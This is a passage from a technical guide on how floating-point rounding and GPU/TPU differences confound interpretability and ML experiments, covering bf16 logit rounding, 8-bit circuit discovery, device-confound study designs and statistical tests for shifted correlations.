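The reported explanation is that Pythia-70M's logits are around 1,061, and bf16 can represent only multiples of 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. The two highest logits typically differ by 0.73, so they usually round to the same number. The table shows how this rounding would affect three words.

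| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before rounding | 1,061.00 | 1,060.27 | 1,059.50 |
| Logit in bf16 | 1,064 | 1,064 | 1,056 |
| Word A's odds against this word, before rounding | – | 2 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Word A's odds against this word, in bf16 | – | 1 to 1 | about 3,000 to 1 |

The model can no longer distinguish A from B, and it now gives C almost no probability. If C is the correct word, the loss for that prediction increases by several nats.

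These numbers would be just as bad for patching experiments. The true logit difference of 3.36 between Mary and John, for example, could only come out as 0 or 8. A small effect would usually vanish but occasionally appear as a jump of 8.

The large offset doesn't affect the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 1,061 from every logit before rounding would bring the important ones close to zero, where bf16's steps are far smaller. Calculating the logits in fp32 should also help if the earlier layers are accurate enough. Converting the logits to fp32 after rounding doesn't help, because a logit already rounded to 1,064 keeps that value.

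Each rounding step here is correct, but rounding can still distort a study's results, because the errors are not always small compared with the differences the study measures.

### Circuit discovery in 8 bits

Rounding can also hide the effects that a patching experiment is meant to detect. Automated circuit discovery, or ACDC, searches for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. It patches the connections between components one at a time and removes a connection if patching it changes the output by less than a set threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit.

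Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, tried to speed up ACDC on GPT-2's IOI task by rounding all weights and activations from 32 bits to 8, but the resulting circuits were much less accurate. Standard ACDC had an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98, depending on how it measured changes in the output, for ranking the known circuit's connections above the others. The paper's final method improved on plain 8-bit rounding by more than 40% across three tasks. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, plain rounding must have scored about 0.71 or less.

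One of the two causes they identify is that very small numbers become zero, so a connection with a small but real effect appears to have none. They put the limit at 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016. The limit may be lower than that, because the 8-bit format they used can represent some smaller numbers, down to about 0.002, if the software uses them. But the thresholds in circuit discovery can also be small.

The other cause is rounding during addition. With only three fraction bits, the only numbers available from 16 to 32 are the even integers, so adding 0.9 to 16 gives 16 again. Every layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so if the total is large, a change in one connection can disappear before it reaches the next layer.

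Chauhan's probe, by contrast, performed about equally well with 4-bit and fp16 weights. Patching one connection is a harder test of low precision because ACDC depends on measuring a small difference between two almost identical runs, while the probe combined thousands of numbers to separate two classes of answers. Wang and colleagues also rounded the activations, not just the weights.

Their solution keeps the attention head under test in fp32 and runs the other heads in 8 bits, with bf16 for the rest of the model. They report that this preserves ACDC's accuracy while cutting its running time by up to 80%. The result supports their explanation, because the 8-bit format did little harm once it no longer applied to the head they were measuring.

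### Telling an error from rounding

The size of a difference, measured in steps of the number format, is a good first indication of its cause. When Khatri changed only the batch size, 16-bit activations typically moved by two to four steps. In the GPT-2 failure, the logit difference moved by 4.36. Neighbouring fp32 numbers below 512 are at most about 0.00003 apart, so if the logits were in that range, the change was more than 100,000 steps, far more than ordinary rounding in a 12-layer model should produce.

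This comparison makes sense only when both runs process the same text and nothing has been retrained, because rounding can have very large effects after a word changes or during training. The median is also a better measure than the largest value, because steps become tiny near zero, so an activation that should be almost zero can be thousands of steps off for harmless reasons.

Pythia-70M would pass this test, because rounding a logit to the nearest multiple of 8 moves it by at most half a step, but the model loses most of its ability to predict text. To catch this kind of error, a researcher has to check that the model still does something it is known to do. For Pythia-70M, the loss of 4.55 that Salishev and colleagues reported can serve as a reference, as long as the new measurement uses the same 128-token passages.

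For GPT-2, pbalogh suggests that TransformerLens run the Mary and John sentence automatically on MPS and warn the user if the logit difference is negative. A fault that only halved the difference would pass, so comparing the result with +3.36 would be stricter. Even then, a short sentence can't reveal a fault that appears only in long prompts or large batches. A newly trained network, such as Simon's autoencoder, may also have no known behaviour to compare with.

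Repeating the run at higher precision helps to separate rounding errors from programming errors. Rounding errors should shrink in proportion to the gaps between the numbers a format can represent, as the effect of batch size did in Khatri's 16-bit runs. We wouldn't expect a programming error to follow this pattern. For example, in *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, louislichen got different results for the same prompts depending on whether they ran together or one at a time. Rounding often causes such differences, but here correcting how the software handled padding, the filler that makes prompts equally long, fixed part of the problem. An error in the padding should be about as large in fp32 as in bf16.

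Gemma's overflow and the failure of 8-bit circuit discovery also disappear at higher precision, so rerunning at higher precision can't distinguish harmless rounding from a format that is unsuitable for the model. The check can also mislead because changing the format usually changes the kernel. If only the bf16 kernel has a bug, switching to fp32 will remove it and make it look like rounding. For the GPT-2 failure, the check can't be run on the same GPU, since the model was already running in fp32 and MPS does not support 64-bit numbers. A CPU does support them, and running on it also avoids the MPS kernels.

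## Whether to hold the device fixed or repeat the study on several

A researcher comparing two models, or two kinds of prompt, can run both on one device or repeat the whole study on several. A claim about a model should hold on any working GPU, and a study on one device can't show that it does. People who worry about device confounds still usually recommend one device, because hardware that both conditions share seems unable to explain a difference between them.

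### Why a shared device effect cancels

Suppose that the true values in two conditions are A and B, and that the device adds d to every measurement. The difference between the conditions is then

$$(A + d) - (B + d) = A - B$$

The researcher doesn't need to know how large d is, or even that it exists. If the conditions ran on two devices with different effects, the result would include the difference between those effects.

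Only measurements that will be subtracted from each other have to come from the same device. A researcher can therefore spread the prompts over several devices, as long as both measurements in each comparison come from the same one.

However, the argument assumes d is constant, and ordinary rounding shifts each input by a different amount. Those errors don't cancel unless the two conditions process almost the same text. Sharing a device mainly removes constant offsets, such as one from an extra start token. It also helps keep the number format the same throughout, so that one condition isn't much noisier than the other.

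### When the effect differs between conditions

If the device adds d_A in one condition and d_B in the other, part of the device effect remains:

$$(A + d_A) - (B + d_B) = (A - B) + (d_A - d_B)$$

The table shows this for an invented study that compares the average probe score on long and short prompts.

| | Long prompts | Short prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 2.30 | 2.10 | 0.20 |
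| GPU 1 adds 0.05 to both | 2.35 | 2.15 | 0.20 |
| GPU 2 adds 0.09 to long prompts and 0.02 to short ones | 2.39 | 2.12 | 0.27 |
| GPU 3 adds 0.01 to long prompts and 0.04 to short ones | 2.31 | 2.14 | 0.17 |

GPU 2 exaggerates the difference by 35%, and would do so again on every repeat.

Text length can cause this because it affects which kernels run. Cankaya found that on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, the standard matrix library sometimes switches to a separate family of kernels for texts shorter than 250 tokens. A researcher who compares 100-token prompts with 1,000-token prompts on a single H100 may therefore be comparing two kernels as well. Long prompts also take more memory, which often forces a smaller batch.

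The size of the activations matters too. Suppose a probe subtracts one activation from another, and the values are 500 and 499 in one condition but 5 and 4 in the other. The true score is 1 in both. In bf16, 499 rounds to 500, so the first score becomes 0 while the second remains 1. The two conditions appear to differ, even though they used the same chip, kernel and number format.

Sharing a device also doesn't protect against a faulty backend, such as the one on pbalogh's Mac, because the backend can produce wrong results for both conditions and repeat them exactly on every run.

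### A study with very small contrasts

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, had good reason to hold the device fixed. They tested whether a language model that reads a company's annual report uses the risks described there when it recommends buying, holding or selling the stock. For each of 12 companies, they inserted either a paragraph about a specific risk or one of five neutral paragraphs of equal length. They measured the risk's effect as the probability of "sell" with the risk paragraph minus the average probability with the neutral ones. They then lengthened the document with unrelated text.

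In Liu and Liu's main model, which has 9 billion weights, the risk paragraph raised the probability of "sell" by 3.2 percentage points in a 2,000-token document, 0.5 points at 8,000 tokens, 0.1 at 32,000 and 0.4 at 128,000. Because several of the contrasts were so small, they held hardware variation constant instead of averaging over it. They used one library version, one kernel path for the model's attention layers, one number format and one device policy for all paired conditions.

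The order in which Liu and Liu subtracted also helps. They first compared the risk paragraph with the neutral ones at each length, then compared those differences across lengths. The first step removes any device effect that depends on length but not on the inserted paragraph. Comparing a 2,000-token document directly with a 128,000-token one would mix length's effect on the model with its effect on the kernels.

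Fixing the environment was not enough, because bf16 was too coarse. The model's logits came in steps of about 0.125. If "sell" has a probability of 30%, raising its logit by one step adds about 2.7 percentage points, almost as much as the 3.2-point effect at 2,000 tokens. They therefore recalculated the logits for the three recommendations in fp32 from the last layer's activations.

They also measured how large a difference irrelevant text could produce by inserting ten irrelevant paragraphs for each company and length, in the same way as the risk paragraph. At 128,000 tokens, the 95% confidence interval for the risk paragraph's effect lay just above zero, which would normally count as evidence of an effect. But the irrelevant paragraphs produced effects of similar size, with a p-value of 0.95, so Liu and Liu concluded that the risk no longer had a measurable influence. The effects of the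 irrelevant paragraphs reflect both rounding and the model's reactions to any new text, so they can't show how much of the background variation came from the hardware. Comparing against them still guards against mistaking a small d_A − d_B for a finding.

Even in this controlled study, Liu and Liu found a defect in how the GPUs on their computing platform communicated. They discarded every result from the affected setup and produced them again on one they had checked.

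### The case for several devices

Interpretability researchers usually make claims about a model, not about a model running on a particular GPU. If a finding disappears on another GPU that works correctly, it describes the combination of the model and the original GPU. Repeating the measurement on the original GPU won't reveal this dependence. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues found that a V100 and an H100 each reproduced their own score exactly, but the two scores differed.

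*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) measured how much a single-device study of AlphaFold 3 can miss. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and the smaller molecules, called ligands, that bind to them. For each random seed, it generates five candidate structures and ranks them by a confidence-based score. Pazienza ran it on 60 protein-ligand complexes with five seeds each. The hardware included two generations of Google's TPU chips, NVIDIA GPUs and a CPU.

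Recompiling the program on either TPU never changed the top-ranked candidate, but switching from one TPU generation to the other changed it in 18.0% of the 300 predictions. The old and new top candidates were usually very similar. Changing the platform altered whether the top candidate counted as correct in only 3.3% to 3.7% of predictions, compared with about 10% for changing the seed.

Even so, the success rate of the program's final answers differed between platforms by up to 6.7 percentage points (4 of 60 complexes), with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 13.3 points. Someone who used only one TPU generation could have recompiled the program many times without seeing this difference.

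Differences between devices have been smaller for language models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares accuracy on NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI300X and finds differences of 0.24 to 0.94 points. Changing the temperature on the same hardware made 1.3 to 9.4 times as much difference. The rate of fabricated answers differed by up to 2.58 points between the two chips, but it differed by a comparable amount between two servers with the same hardware. Repeating the study on both manufacturers' chips shows whether a conclusion about temperature holds on both, which an NVIDIA-only study can't show.

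Getting the same result on several devices rules out only the effects that differ between them. Every correct bf16 device rounds 499 to 500, so the false difference in the earlier example could appear on all of them. Two Macs might also share a bug, so a second device from another manufacturer is a stronger test than another card from the same product line.

### One score that stayed the same and codes that did not

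The device can matter more for some measurements than for others in the same study. In *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions*, Jadhav (2026) worked with Moto, a system that learns robot control from video. Its tokenizer describes the change between two video frames with eight codes from a vocabulary of 128. Jadhav trained versions of the tokenizer to group drawn shapes in the same way as a macaque's premotor cortex, a brain region involved in planning movement.

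To score the match, Jadhav calculated how different the shapes in each pair were according to the tokenizer and according to the brain recordings, then correlated the ranks of these differences. Jadhav used four types of NVIDIA GPU and scored some versions of the tokenizer on more than one type. Each of those versions got the same scores, to every digit, on the different GPUs. For two versions, the score for one recording session differed on a CPU.

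The codes for robot video were less stable, with 2.5% to 8% of 10,240 code assignments differing between an A30 and an A100. Jadhav therefore used a single GPU type for comparisons involving robot video.

The tokenizer picks the code nearest to a vector, so a tiny error can change its choice when two codes are almost equally near. Training seems to have left many vectors almost equally near two codes. Switching the released tokenizer from fp32 to bf16 changed 74% of its codes, and switching to TF32 changed 21%. In a tokenizer with random weights, bf16 changed only 2%.

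The similarity score is less sensitive because it counts how often each code appears for a shape and then keeps only the ranks of the differences between shapes. The test used five shapes, which form ten pairs, so without ties the score for one session can change only in steps of about 0.012. A small disturbance usually leaves it unchanged. Identical scores therefore don't show that the codes were identical. The scores also came from drawings, not robot video.

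The device still mattered much less than the training seed. Two tokenizers trained from different seeds agreed on 4.1% of codes after the best possible relabelling, compared with 3.9% for a random pairing. One of these runs had also moved from an A100 to an A10 and back during training, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the seed.

### Comparing within a device, then across devices

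The two recommendations are compatible because they serve different purposes. Running both conditions on one device makes the difference between them easier to interpret, and repeating the comparison on another device tests whether the conclusion depends on the first device. A researcher with two GPUs should run both conditions on each GPU, calculate the difference within each, and compare the two differences.

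In the invented example, GPU 2 gives a difference of 0.27 and GPU 3 gives 0.17. Both support the conclusion that long prompts have higher scores, but the size of the difference remains uncertain. If the researcher had run the long prompts on GPU 3 and the short ones on GPU 1, the difference would have been 0.16, with no second estimate to compare it with.

A study's conclusions can hold on a second device even if its numbers change. Xu and Chen reached the same nine conclusions on a second GPU even though more than half of the outputs had changed. But researchers should decide in advance what would count as the same conclusion, especially if it depends on a cutoff. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) tested how well a language model answers questions from saved readings of texts. Combining eight readings lowered accuracy by 26.25 points,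 and a correction had to recover at least half of that loss, or 13.125 points, to earn a particular label. It recovered 13.75 points, clearing the cutoff by one question out of 160. A different GPU could easily change that label without changing the finding that the correction helps, which stayed statistically significant no matter which single answer was changed.

If the devices disagree, higher precision may make them agree. AlphaFold 3 does part of its calculation in bf16 and leaves the precision of some fp32 matrix products to the backend. By default, those products use bf16 on TPUs, TF32 on NVIDIA GPUs and full fp32 on CPUs, so the same settings gave different precision on different types of device. All five GPUs and TPUs agreed on nearly every prediction only when Pazienza both ran the bf16 part in fp32 and required full fp32 precision for those products.

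### When a model fits on only one device

Larger models need more memory, so the choice of device often depends on model size. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares activations across language models. The smaller models ran on one RTX 5090, a 14-billion-weight model ran partly on that GPU and partly on a CPU, and the models with about 70 billion weights ran on two A100s. A trend from small to large models could therefore include an effect of hardware. In the split model, a change between consecutive layers could also coincide with the move between GPU and CPU. All the models used bf16, so the number format did not vary.

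The simplest solution is to run the small model on the large card too. Let L and S be the true values for the large and small models. If each runs on its own card, the measured difference is

$$(L - S) + d_{\text{big card}}(L) - d_{\text{small card}}(S)$$

Rerunning the small model on the big card replaces the last term with d_big card(S). The small card then no longer affects the comparison, although the big card may still affect the two models differently. If the large model fits only in fp16, the small one should run in fp16 too. Khatri could have removed the confound between format and GPU in the two larger models by also running them in bf16 on the A100.

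This control run can't show what the large model would have done in fp32 or on another GPU. It also has to run the model itself rather than reuse saved activations. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 14-billion-weight model that ran in fp16 on a modified RTX 3090 because of its size. The paper reports that relative measurements were stable across hardware, citing a check that reproduced earlier results for a 7-billion-weight model. But that check ran on a CPU using saved activations, so it supports the stability of the later analysis, not of the activations.

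If the small model's original card is no longer available, or the large model's card is too expensive to rent again, a third model that has run on both cards can roughly indicate the hardware effect. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) recommends running the same model on both devices to measure a hardware offset in speed. An offset in activations is harder to apply to other models because it may depend on the model.

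*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) shows this for models that generate images. In one model, changing the GPU had an effect of about the same order as changing the batch size, while in another the GPU had the smaller effect. Another model, Emu3.5, had no matching run on a second GPU, so the paper rightly treats the GPU's effect on it as unmeasured rather than zero.

### Comparing with published numbers

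A comparison with a published result usually involves two devices, and the one used for the published result is often unknown. If a researcher measures A + d_A and compares it with a published B + d_B, where d_A and d_B are the device effects, the researcher can't separate those effects from A − B using the two totals alone.

Researchers can avoid this by remeasuring the published condition. Before testing any new tokenizers in a robot simulation, Jadhav ran Moto's released control policy through the same evaluation. It completed an average of 3.13 tasks in a row, with a standard error of 0.06, compared with the published 3.10. This suggests that the new setup reproduces the old one well enough, and later comparisons can use results from the new setup alone. A second check gave a success rate of 50.7%, compared with a published 52.5%, but Moto's developers had not said how they chose the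 training data. The 1.8-point gap could come from the data, the length of training, the hardware or chance.

Researchers can do the same with their own older results. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports close agreement between original and repeated scores after the GPU, driver and software packages changed. It warns that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, might be more sensitive to such changes.

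When the published condition can't be repeated, perhaps because the model is no longer available, the size of known hardware effects can help in judging a difference from the published score. *JET* (2026) compares CUDA with Vulkan, a backend that works on GPUs from several manufacturers, on the same RTX 4090. Switching between the two changed 12 to 16 answers out of 570, depending on the model. Accuracy would move by 2.8 points if all 16 changes went in the same direction, but typically by about 0.7 points if each was equally likely to help or hurt. A half-point lead over a published score on a test of this size may therefore come from the backend.

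Published answers to individual questions are much more useful than a total because they show how many answers changed in each direction and can sometimes identify the backend. For all three models in *JET*, new Vulkan runs matched the stored answers and probabilities from earlier runs, which linked the reported results to that backend. For activations, a few saved vectors from known prompts could be used in the same way.

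Without such data, a large difference from a published result can still be informative, but a small one can't support a claim about the models. If one paper reports a correlation of 0.44 and a new study finds 0.38 on an unknown combination of hardware and software, the researcher should rerun the original model and prompts before trying to explain the drop.

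## How to test for a device confound

A researcher who suspects that a different GPU explains part of a result can test this with both devices and a few hundred of the study's prompts. The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort. A failure at an early step can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if a backend gives wrong answers, there is no need to measure its rounding errors.

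### Step 1: record what ran

Details of the setup are hard to recover after a run has finished. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues compared a V100 with an H100, they recorded the following for every run:

- the GPU's model name and unique ID
- the name of the machine and the job number
- the driver version
- the versions of PyTorch, CUDA, NumPy and cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels
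- six settings for precision and determinism, such as whether the GPU could use TF32

They took the card's ID directly from CUDA, because "GPU 0" on a shared cluster can be a different card each time. The driver version came back empty on both machines. A short trial run would have revealed this in time. For language models, the record should also include the number format, batch size, padding and attention implementation.

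The device named in the log isn't always the one that ran the computation. In *A predictive, per-engine energy roofline of the Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) used the power draw of each processor to confirm that operations ran on the Neural Engine, a chip that Apple builds into its phones and computers to run neural networks. PyTorch users on a Mac have a similar reason to check, since some operations may run on the CPU instead of MPS.

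The researcher should also keep the inputs fixed. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues saved the exact arrays they fed to their critic and a hash of each (a short code that changes if any bit of the data changes). Before training, they confirmed that the hash of the data split matched the one logged in both earlier runs. For a language model, hashing the token IDs is better than hashing the prompt text, because software can add a start token to an unchanged prompt.

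### Step 2: check a known behaviour against the CPU

The researcher should run a few prompts with a known answer on each device and compare the results with an fp32 run on a CPU. For GPT-2 small, one such prompt is the Mary and John sentence, where the logit difference should be close to +3.36. This check catches faults, which averaging will not remove. Ten prompts are enough to expose a failure as large as the one on pbalogh's Mac, so the check is practical even on a slow CPU.

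The researcher should then run some of the study's own prompts, including the longest, at the study's batch size, because artificial inputs can misrepresent the error. Bryngelson compared the Neural Engine with a higher-precision reference and found that switching from artificial to real images reduced the relative error to 0.16% for one image model and raised it to 2.6% for another.

### Step 3: find the noise floor

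The noise floor is how much a result varies when the device stays the same. A difference between devices is evidence of a device effect only if it exceeds this floor.

The researcher should restart the program for each repeat, because some software chooses its kernels at startup by timing several candidates. Pazienza found this with the protein model AlphaFold 3. Reusing the compiled program gave identical results, but recompiling it on an NVIDIA L4 changed the top-ranked structure in 7.3% of predictions. With kernel timing switched off, all 300 repeated predictions were bit-identical.

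Without this floor, one of Pazienza's comparisons could have been misleading. The L4 and the A100 ranked different candidates first in 12.0% of predictions, but recompiling on the A100 alone changed the top candidate in 10.0%. The excess was 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 5.7, so this comparison doesn't show that the choice of GPU mattered. Between the H100 and the A100, the excess was 10.7 points, with an interval from 6.3 to 15.0.

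Matching repeats don't prove that a device never varies. If none of n independent repeats shows a change, the true rate of change could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at 95% confidence. That is 1.0% after 300 repeats, 26% after 10 and 78% after 2.

When repeated runs are bit-identical, the noise floor is zero, so any difference between devices exceeds it. Changing the batch size on one device then gives a more useful baseline, because it alters the rounding errors while keeping the chip the same. If switching GPUs changes the activations about as much as raising the batch size from 8 prompts to 16, the difference between GPUs is probably ordinary rounding error.

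### Step 4: replay fixed text and compare the layers

In a replay, both devices process the same token IDs, with the same batches and padding, so only the arithmetic can differ. The researcher saves the activations at every layer and calculates the relative difference

$$d = \frac{\lVert a_1 - a_2 \rVert}{\lVert a_1 \rVert}$$

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations on the two devices and the bars stand for the length of a vector. The median of d shows the typical error at each layer, and the maximum shows whether a few prompts behave very differently.

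Ordinary rounding errors usually start small and grow gradually. Bryngelson found that the error in an image model grew by 7–9% per block. In AlphaFold 3, the median difference between devices grew 1.4-fold to 7-fold over 48 blocks. A sudden jump at one layer suggests a problem with an operation there.

If two runs already differ after the model's first step, they probably used different tokens, weights or number formats. That step looks up each token's vector in a table, which involves no long sums whose rounding could vary between devices.

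Pazienza used this kind of comparison to narrow down the cause in AlphaFold 3. For all ten proteins tested, the devices' values already differed on entering the 48 blocks, so the differences must have arisen earlier. Pazienza then compared the programs the compiler produced for the two TPU generations. Before the 48 blocks, both programs had the same number of matrix products but converted numbers between formats a different number of times. The comparison couldn't show which discrepancies changed the results.

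### Step 5: let each device write its own text

Replay leaves out the effect of rounding on the words that a model chooses. To include it, the researcher lets each device answer the prompts at temperature 0, then replays both sets of answers on both devices. Let M(T₁, 2) be the average metric when device 2 processes the text that device 1 wrote. The total difference then splits into two parts:

$$M(T_2, 2) - M(T_1, 1) = \underbrace{M(T_1, 2) - M(T_1, 1)}_{\text{arithmetic}} + \underbrace{M(T_2, 2) - M(T_1, 2)}_{\text{changed text}}$$

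Suppose the metric is 2.30 on device 1 with its own text and 2.40 on device 2 with its own text. If device 2 gives 2.31 on device 1's text, arithmetic accounts for 0.01 of the 0.10 difference and the change in text accounts for 0.09.

All these values should come from replays, even for text that the device generated itself. Generating an answer token by token often uses different kernels from processing the finished answer, so mixing the two would add another difference to the comparison.

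If the study samples words randomly, the answers will differ between runs even on one device. The researcher then needs a second set of answers from device 1 to see how much the metric changes with new answers alone.

### Step 6: recompute the final result

The size of an error in the activations doesn't show whether it affects the conclusion, so Bryngelson also compared the labels that image models assigned. For one model, the Neural Engine changed 33 labels in one direction and 21 in the other. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13% of the time (McNemar's test, p = 0.13), so there was no clear effect on accuracy. But the Neural Engine changed ten times as many labels as the GPU did, so a study should report how many individual verdicts changed as well as the accuracy.

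The researcher should repeat the whole analysis, including any training of probes, because the V100 and the H100 gave different critic scores even for identical activations. It helps to analyse both sets of activations on one machine first, so that any difference in the result comes from the activations. Repeating the analysis on the other machine then shows how much the result depends on the machine that runs the analysis.

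Another test is to compare the effect of switching devices with the effect of random noise. Pazienza added noise of about 0.8% to an intermediate output of AlphaFold 3 on one TPU. This changed the top candidate in 17.5% of predictions, the same percentage as switching between the two TPU generations. An interpretability researcher could add noise as large as the difference found in step 4 and recalculate r. If r changes much more between the devices than with this noise, the hardware errors probably have a consistent direction or affect some prompts more than others.

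### A design with 72 training runs

Steps 3 to 6 can show that two cards give different results, but not that the chip architecture is responsible. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues have proposed a larger test to follow up their V100 and H100 result, though they had not run it when they published the proposal. It would train their critic on four cards, for three cells, with three seeds and two repeats:

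$$4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 72$$

A cell here is a layer and a set of protein positions, because the seed varies separately. The original and repeated runs disagreed strongly on two of the three cells and agreed closely on the third. Including the third cell shows whether sensitivity to the device varies between cells.

The design is crossed, which means that every card trains the critic for every cell with every seed. If the V100s used one seed and the H100s another, nobody could tell the effect of the seed from that of the GPU. Crossing also lets the researchers compare runs that differ in only one respect:

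| What differs | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Repeat | How much one card varies from run to run |
| Card, with the same architecture | Whether two V100s, or two H100s, agree |
| Architecture | Whether V100s differ from H100s by more than cards of one type differ |
| Seed | Whether the device matters more than the random starting point |
| Cell | Whether the device affects some measurements more than others |

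Each card is either a V100 or an H100, so the design has cards nested within architectures, not crossed with them. Each architecture would have 36 training runs but only two cards, and rerunning the same card doesn't measure how other cards of its type behave.

The comparison of architectures therefore rests on four cards, two V100s and two H100s. If something else, such as a setting on each machine, split the cards into two pairs with different results, the split would match the architectures a third of the time by chance, because four cards can form two pairs in three ways. The driver version is a greater danger if all the V100 machines have one version and all the H100 machines have another. Recording the versions reveals this problem, but only matching or deliberately varying them can solve it.

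In a study of activations, prompts would replace cells, and seeds would matter only if the researcher trains something or samples text. Running 200 prompts on four cards with two repeats takes 1,600 forward passes, far less work than training a critic 72 times.

### Whether a correlation has shifted

Suppose that a study found a correlation of 0.44 in 50 items, and a repeat with 50 new items on another GPU finds 0.30. Fisher's test first converts each r to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

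$$f(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + r}{1 - r}$$

This gives 0.472 and 0.310. Each has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), so the difference in units of its standard error is

$$z = \frac{f(0.44) - f(0.30)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{47} + \frac{1}{47}}} = 0.79$$

If the true correlations were equal, samples of this size would differ by at least this much about 43% of the time, so the researcher has no reason yet to attribute the difference to the GPU.

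Running the same 50 items on both devices gives a far more sensitive test. The two correlations then share most of their sampling error, because an unusual prompt is unusual on both devices. Fisher's test for separate samples doesn't account for this shared error and can miss a real shift.

Before testing anything, the researcher can work out how far r could have moved. Let c be the correlation between a metric's values on the two devices, and suppose that the other variable, such as prompt difficulty, is the same on both. If the correlation on device 1 is r₁, the correlation on device 2 has to lie within

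$$r_1 c \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - c^2)}$$

For an r₁ of 0.44, the limits are:

| Correlation between the devices (c) | Lowest possible r on device 2 | Highest possible r on device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 0.999 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.9999 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

These are worst cases, in which the errors line up perfectly with the other variable. Rounding errors unrelated to that variable would leave r close to r₁c. But if the values correlate at 0.99 or more, even the worst case can't lower r from 0.44 to 0.30 for these items.

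If c is lower, a test for dependent correlations can check whether the shift is larger than sampling would explain. One common version is

$$z = \left(f(r_1) - f(r_2)\right)\sqrt{\frac{n - 3}{2(1 - c)h}}, \qquad h = \frac{1 - g\,\overline{r^2}}{1 - \overline{r^2}}, \qquad g = \frac{1 - c}{2(1 - \overline{r^2})}$$

where the bar marks the average of the two squared correlations, and g is set to 1 if it comes out higher. With a c of 0.95, the same drop from 0.44 to 0.30 gives a z of 3.27 instead of 0.79, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand studies.

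Resampling works even if both variables change with the device. The researcher draws 50 items at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each item's values from both devices together. The researcher then calculates r for each device from this sample and subtracts one from the other. After 10,000 rounds of this, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval.

If each item has several seeds, they should stay together in the resampling too, because results for the same prompt are not independent. Pazienza resampled the 60 proteins for this reason, not the 300 separate predictions. If the study pools runs from both devices into one correlation, the researcher should also check whether centring the variables by device changes that correlation.

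### Showing that two devices agree

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, because the study may be too small to detect it. Pazienza ran into this problem when comparing a TPU with the L4, both at their highest precision for matrix products. With two seeds per protein, the devices disagreed on whether the top candidate was correct in 2.5% of predictions, with an interval from 0.0% to 5.8%. Under a rule set in advance, an interval that included zero meant the default precision was responsible for the original difference. With five seeds, the estimate was similar, at 2.3%, but the interval was 0.7% to 4.3%, which reversed the conclusion.

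To show that two devices agree, a researcher has to rule out differences larger than a margin chosen before looking at the data. If a shift of less than 0.05 in r would not affect the study's conclusion, the researcher can use 0.05 as the margin and run two tests, one to rule out a drop of 0.05 or more and the other to rule out a rise of 0.05 or more. The researcher has shown equivalence only if both tests succeed. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the change in r to lie entirely between −0.05 and 0.05.

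Separate samples of 50 are far too small for this. Even if r were exactly 0.44 on both devices, the interval would extend about 0.27 in each direction, and narrowing that to 0.05 would take about 1,400 items per device. With the same 50 items on both devices, the interval would extend only about 0.01 if c were 0.999, but about 0.07 if c were 0.95, so in the second case the researcher would need more than 50 items.

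It is worth checking in advance that a study can meet its margin. Pazienza wanted to find how many seeds would make the devices' success rates agree to within 2 points. With 60 proteins, each one changes the success rate by 1.67 points, and the intervals typically spanned about 10 points. The results from one TPU and the L4 met the criterion with two seeds but failed it with every number from 3 to 20. Pazienza concluded that the study as designed couldn't answer the question.

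Another of Pazienza's criteria was achievable. Two devices counted as agreeing if the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of changed top candidates was below 5%. An upper limit is enough because a share can't be negative.

### Finding the cause

If the devices give different results, the researcher can match their settings one at a time and see when the difference disappears. Pazienza's results show why the researcher also needs to change settings together.

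AlphaFold 3 normally runs its main network, the trunk, in bf16. Pazienza ran it in bf16 and in fp32, each with the default and the highest precision for fp32 matrix products, on a TPU v6e and an L4. The table shows how often the top-ranked candidate differed between the two devices.

| Trunk activations | Default product precision | Highest product precision |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 20.7% | 20.7% |
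| fp32 | 20.0% | 0.3% |

Neither change had much effect alone. Raising the product precision didn't help with a bf16 trunk because the setting applies only to fp32 products. Storing the activations in fp32 didn't help at the default precision because the TPU still converted the numbers to bf16 before multiplying them, and the L4 converted them to TF32. Only the two changes together preserved the extra digits between operations.

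The effect of one setting thus depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is the effect of higher product precision with an fp32 trunk minus the effect with a bf16 trunk:

$$(0.3 - 20.0) - (20.7 - 20.7) = -19.7 \text{ points}$$

With both changes, all ten pairs of the five GPUs and TPUs met the 5% criterion. A researcher who had only tried each change separately would have concluded that precision didn't matter. Pazienza still doesn't know which operation caused the original difference.

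A setting that makes one device's results repeatable won't necessarily make them match another device's. A flag that forces deterministic operations stopped the L4's answers from changing after recompilation. But the L4 and the TPU still ranked different candidates first in 21.0% of predictions, and turning on the flag changed the L4's top candidate in 11.3%.

These percentages are specific to protein structure prediction. AlphaFold 3's two best candidates often have nearly equal scores, with a median gap of 0.0012, so a tiny error can swap their order. An average probe score would be much less sensitive to such errors. The method also applies to language models, where testing every combination of four settings with two values each takes 16 replays of the same prompts.

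### Causes that resemble a device effect

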